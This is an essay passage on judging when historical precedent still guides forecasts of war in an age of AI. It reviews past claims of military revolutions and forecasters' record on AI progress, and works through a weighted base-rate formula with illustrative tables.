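The Harvard professors Richard Neustadt and Ernest May proposed a remedy in their 1986 book, *Thinking in Time*. Officials should first write down what they know, what is unclear and what they are presuming. They should then list how the present resembles and differs from each past case they have in mind. There may be several such cases. When North Korea attacked in 1950, President Truman thought of Japan in Manchuria, Italy in Ethiopia and Germany in Austria, according to The Good Men Project's summary of the book. *The use of history for business decision makers* (Silberzahn & Jones,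 2011) presents a version of the method with a further step, which is to work out what each likeness or difference implies. This step matters most, because any two situations differ in countless ways and most of the differences are unimportant.

George Ball, a senior State Department official, had made such a list for Korea and Vietnam in October 1964. The first three columns below follow his memorandum, and the last gives a plausible implication of each difference.

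| | Korea, 1950 | Vietnam, 1964 | Implication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign support | A UN mandate and troops from many countries | Little help from allies | The United States would bear most of the cost |
| Local government | Stable | In chaos | Military success might not last |
| Local population | Newly independent and willing to fight | Tired after almost twenty years of war | Americans would do more of the fighting |
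| Enemy attack | An open invasion by a large army | Slow infiltration | There would be no front line to hold |

Johnson's advisers rejected Ball's argument and escalated the war. Listing the differences evidently isn't enough if people who already favour a policy can dismiss them as details. Neustadt and May suggest a further safeguard, "Alexander's question", named after Russell Alexander, a public-health expert who advised the American government in 1976. A soldier had died of swine flu, and officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. Alexander asked what new information would change their minds about vaccinating the whole country, and they had no good answer. No pandemic came, and the government stopped the vaccinations after more than 40 million people had received them and some had developed a paralysing nerve disorder.

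The question is useful because it makes people commit to a test before they know the result. History News Network, discussing Neustadt and May, similarly argues that history is most useful for challenging what people already believe. However, Neustadt and May illustrated their method with cases whose outcomes they knew, so their book is weak evidence that the method improves decisions made before the outcome is known.

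### Five claims that history no longer applied

In 1898 the railway financier Ivan Bloch published six volumes arguing that modern rifles and artillery had made war between great powers suicidal and so, in practice, impossible. He predicted that soldiers would have to dig in, that attacks over open ground would fail with enormous losses, and that a long stalemate would end in hunger, bankruptcy and revolution. He was right about much of this. The Western Front became a line of trenches within months of the war's start in 1914, and the Russian, German, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires all fell during or soon after the war. But he misjudged the political effect of the new weapons. Governments went to war anyway, and the main powers found the money and food to fight for years.

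The Italian general Giulio Douhet argued in *The Command of the Air* (1921) that bombers had made armies and navies secondary. He thought nothing could reliably stop them, and that people under attack from explosives, fire and poison gas would soon force their governments to surrender. He was wrong about both the technology and the politics. Radar helped fighters intercept bombers, explosives did less damage than he had assumed, and nobody dropped gas on Europe's cities in the Second World War. German bombing killed about 43,000 British civilians in the winter of 1940–41 without bringing Britain close to surrender. Germany endured much heavier bombing and fought until Allied armies had overrun it. Japan fits Douhet's theory better because it surrendered before an invasion, but by then it faced atomic bombs, a naval blockade and a Soviet attack.

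British officials made a similar mistake by relying on precedent. They estimated from the German raids of the First World War that each ton of bombs would kill or injure about fifty people. By the late 1930s they expected 600,000 deaths in the first two months of a war. Bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the entire Second World War.

The American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946) that armed forces had until then existed mainly to win wars, and must now exist mainly to avert them. He reasoned that no defence against atomic bombs would be good enough, and that having more bombs than a rival would matter little once each side could destroy the other's cities. He was right about the technology and largely right about its political effect, since nuclear-armed states have never fought a full-scale war with each other. The close calls of the 1962 Cuban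 missile crisis suggest that luck may have helped his prediction hold. He went too far in adding that armed forces could have almost no other useful purpose, as the United States was fighting in Korea four years later. Governments also did not accept his view of numbers, and by the mid-1980s the two superpowers had more than 60,000 warheads between them.

*The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment concluded in the early 1990s that a military revolution was probably beginning. O'Hanlon recalls that enthusiasts expected many other military technologies to start improving as fast as computers. Some imagined that light vehicles travelling at up to 200 kilometres an hour would replace tanks, or that new sensors would make the oceans transparent. But engines and armour improved much more slowly than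 computers, and light still cannot travel more than about 200 metres through seawater. The claim of a revolution therefore failed mainly for technical reasons, but also for political ones in Iraq, where American-led forces took Baghdad in three weeks in 2003 and then fought an insurgency for years.

*The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, a Foreign Affairs essay, lists names, such as "network-centric warfare" and "transformation", under which Washington has called for this change since 1992 without achieving it. The essay still predicts that AI and other new technologies will change war as radically as those that Bloch studied. That prediction may be right, but after three decades of similar announcements, a list of inventions is not enough to support it.

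Predictions of cyberwar became common in the same period. In their 2010 book *Cyber War*, Richard Clarke, a former White House official, and Robert Knake described an attack that could black out American cities, derail trains and kill thousands of people within fifteen minutes. The political scientist Thomas Rid replied in the article "Cyber War Will Not Take Place". He argued that an act of war must be violent, be a means of forcing an enemy to do something, and have a political purpose. No known cyberattack met all three conditions, so he classed such attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion.

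Hackers have since shown that some of the technology works. In 2015 they cut off power to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours, and in 2017 malicious software called NotPetya did an estimated $10 billion of damage around the world. But neither attack won political concessions from Ukraine, and Russia later did far more damage to the country's power stations with missiles and drones. The predictions overestimated the scale of the attacks and their political effect. Rid's forecast succeeded partly because of how he defined war, and attacks that fall outside his definition can still do serious harm. If Sulmeyer is right that a shortage of experts has held attackers back, AI could still make the old predictions come true.

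All five claims were at least partly wrong about how people would respond to what a technology could do. Bloch overestimated how cautious governments would be, and Douhet underestimated how much civilians would endure. Because the errors didn't all go in the same direction, we can't correct predictions about AI just by assuming that people who announce a revolution exaggerate the danger.

These five are also a selected sample. Writers still discuss them because they were influential and make good stories, so the share that failed is not evidence of how often claims of novelty fail in general. Choosing other authors would change that share. In *One World or None*, also published in 1946, leading atomic scientists argued that the world had to choose between international control of the bomb and catastrophe, but neither has happened in the eighty years since. The sample also omits people who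 wrongly thought little had changed. Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, told President Truman in 1945 that the atomic bomb would never go off.

### Forecasters have underestimated AI

In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on long-term risks such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Some were experts in these fields, and others were "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting many kinds of events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

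Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI models scored much higher than either group expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and understanding of long texts. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate.

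This record supports giving more weight to rapid progress in AI, and less to confident claims that some ability is decades away. People who expect AI to transform war sometimes cite it as support too, but benchmark scores rise as models improve, whereas wars begin when particular leaders decide to fight. Forecasters who underestimate benchmark scores could still overestimate the chance of war. Better AI might also make war less likely, for instance if Fearon is right that it will favour defenders.

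Benchmark forecasts are also much easier to check than forecasts of war. A forecaster who is too cautious about next year's models will find out within a year, but nobody can tell from one peaceful year whether the risk of war was 1% or 5%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on events six to 24 months ahead, with a record of who was right. The tournaments could include military questions, such as whether one pilot will control ten drones in combat by a certain date. These would test how well forecasters understand armies' use of AI, which is more relevant to war than performance on a mathematics test.

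Forecasters also disagree about how to read their own surveys. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey that asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting skill. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the findings in the full report are very different from the Institute's summary of them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer.

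### Combining a base rate with the chance that it no longer holds

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether past cases could guide forecasts of advanced AI, but a forecaster can include both possibilities in one estimate. Let *w* be the probability that AI has removed the constraints that kept the risk of war at its past level. If those constraints still hold, the yearly risk is *r*₁, and if they don't, it is *r*₂. The overall risk for the coming year is

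*P* = (1 − *w*)*r*₁ + *wr*₂.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the familiar world has a 70% weight and a yearly risk of 1%, and the unfamiliar world has a 30% weight and a yearly risk of 5%. The total is

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% = 0.7% + 1.5% = 2.2%.

About two-thirds of the risk comes from the unfamiliar world, even though the forecaster thinks that world is less likely. Better historical data would therefore help only a little. Raising the familiar rate from 1% to 1.2% would add 0.14 percentage points to the total risk, while raising the unfamiliar rate from 5% to 10% would add 1.5 points.

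The table keeps the familiar rate at 1% and varies the other two numbers. In the 0.5% column, AI makes war less likely.

| Weight on the unfamiliar world | If its yearly risk is 0.5% | If its yearly risk is 5% | If its yearly risk is 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.95% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 30% | 0.85% | 2.2% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 0.75% | 3.0% | 5.5% |

Someone who is sure that AI breaks with the past still has to decide which column to use.

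The formula is also easy to abuse, because a forecaster could reach almost any total by inventing a frightening enough scenario. For example, giving a 3% weight to a world in which war has a 50% chance every year adds 1.5 percentage points, as much as the unfamiliar world added in the first example. One safeguard is to ask Alexander's question about each scenario before giving it any weight.

New evidence should change the weight according to how much more likely it is in one world than in the other. A weight of 30% on the unfamiliar world means odds of 30 to 70. If the evidence is four times as likely in that world, the odds become 120 to 70, or a weight of 63%. Each row of the next table starts from the first example. The first three ratios are guesses, and the last follows from the two yearly rates.

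| Evidence | Likelihood in the unfamiliar world compared with the familiar one | New weight on the unfamiliar world | New yearly risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An army develops and fields a major weapon in two years instead of ten | 4 times | 63% | 3.5% |
| An AI model sets a benchmark record | 1.2 times | 34% | 2.4% |
| A rival copies an important military use of AI within a year | 0.5 times | 18% | 1.7% |
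| Ten years pass without a war | 0.66 times | 22% | 1.9% |

Record benchmark scores should only slightly change how much weight we give to precedent, because people who expect armies to adopt AI slowly also expect the models to keep improving. Much faster weapons development should change it more, because a constraint familiar from past cases would have weakened. Ten years of peace would be weak evidence, as is the absence of nuclear war since 1945.
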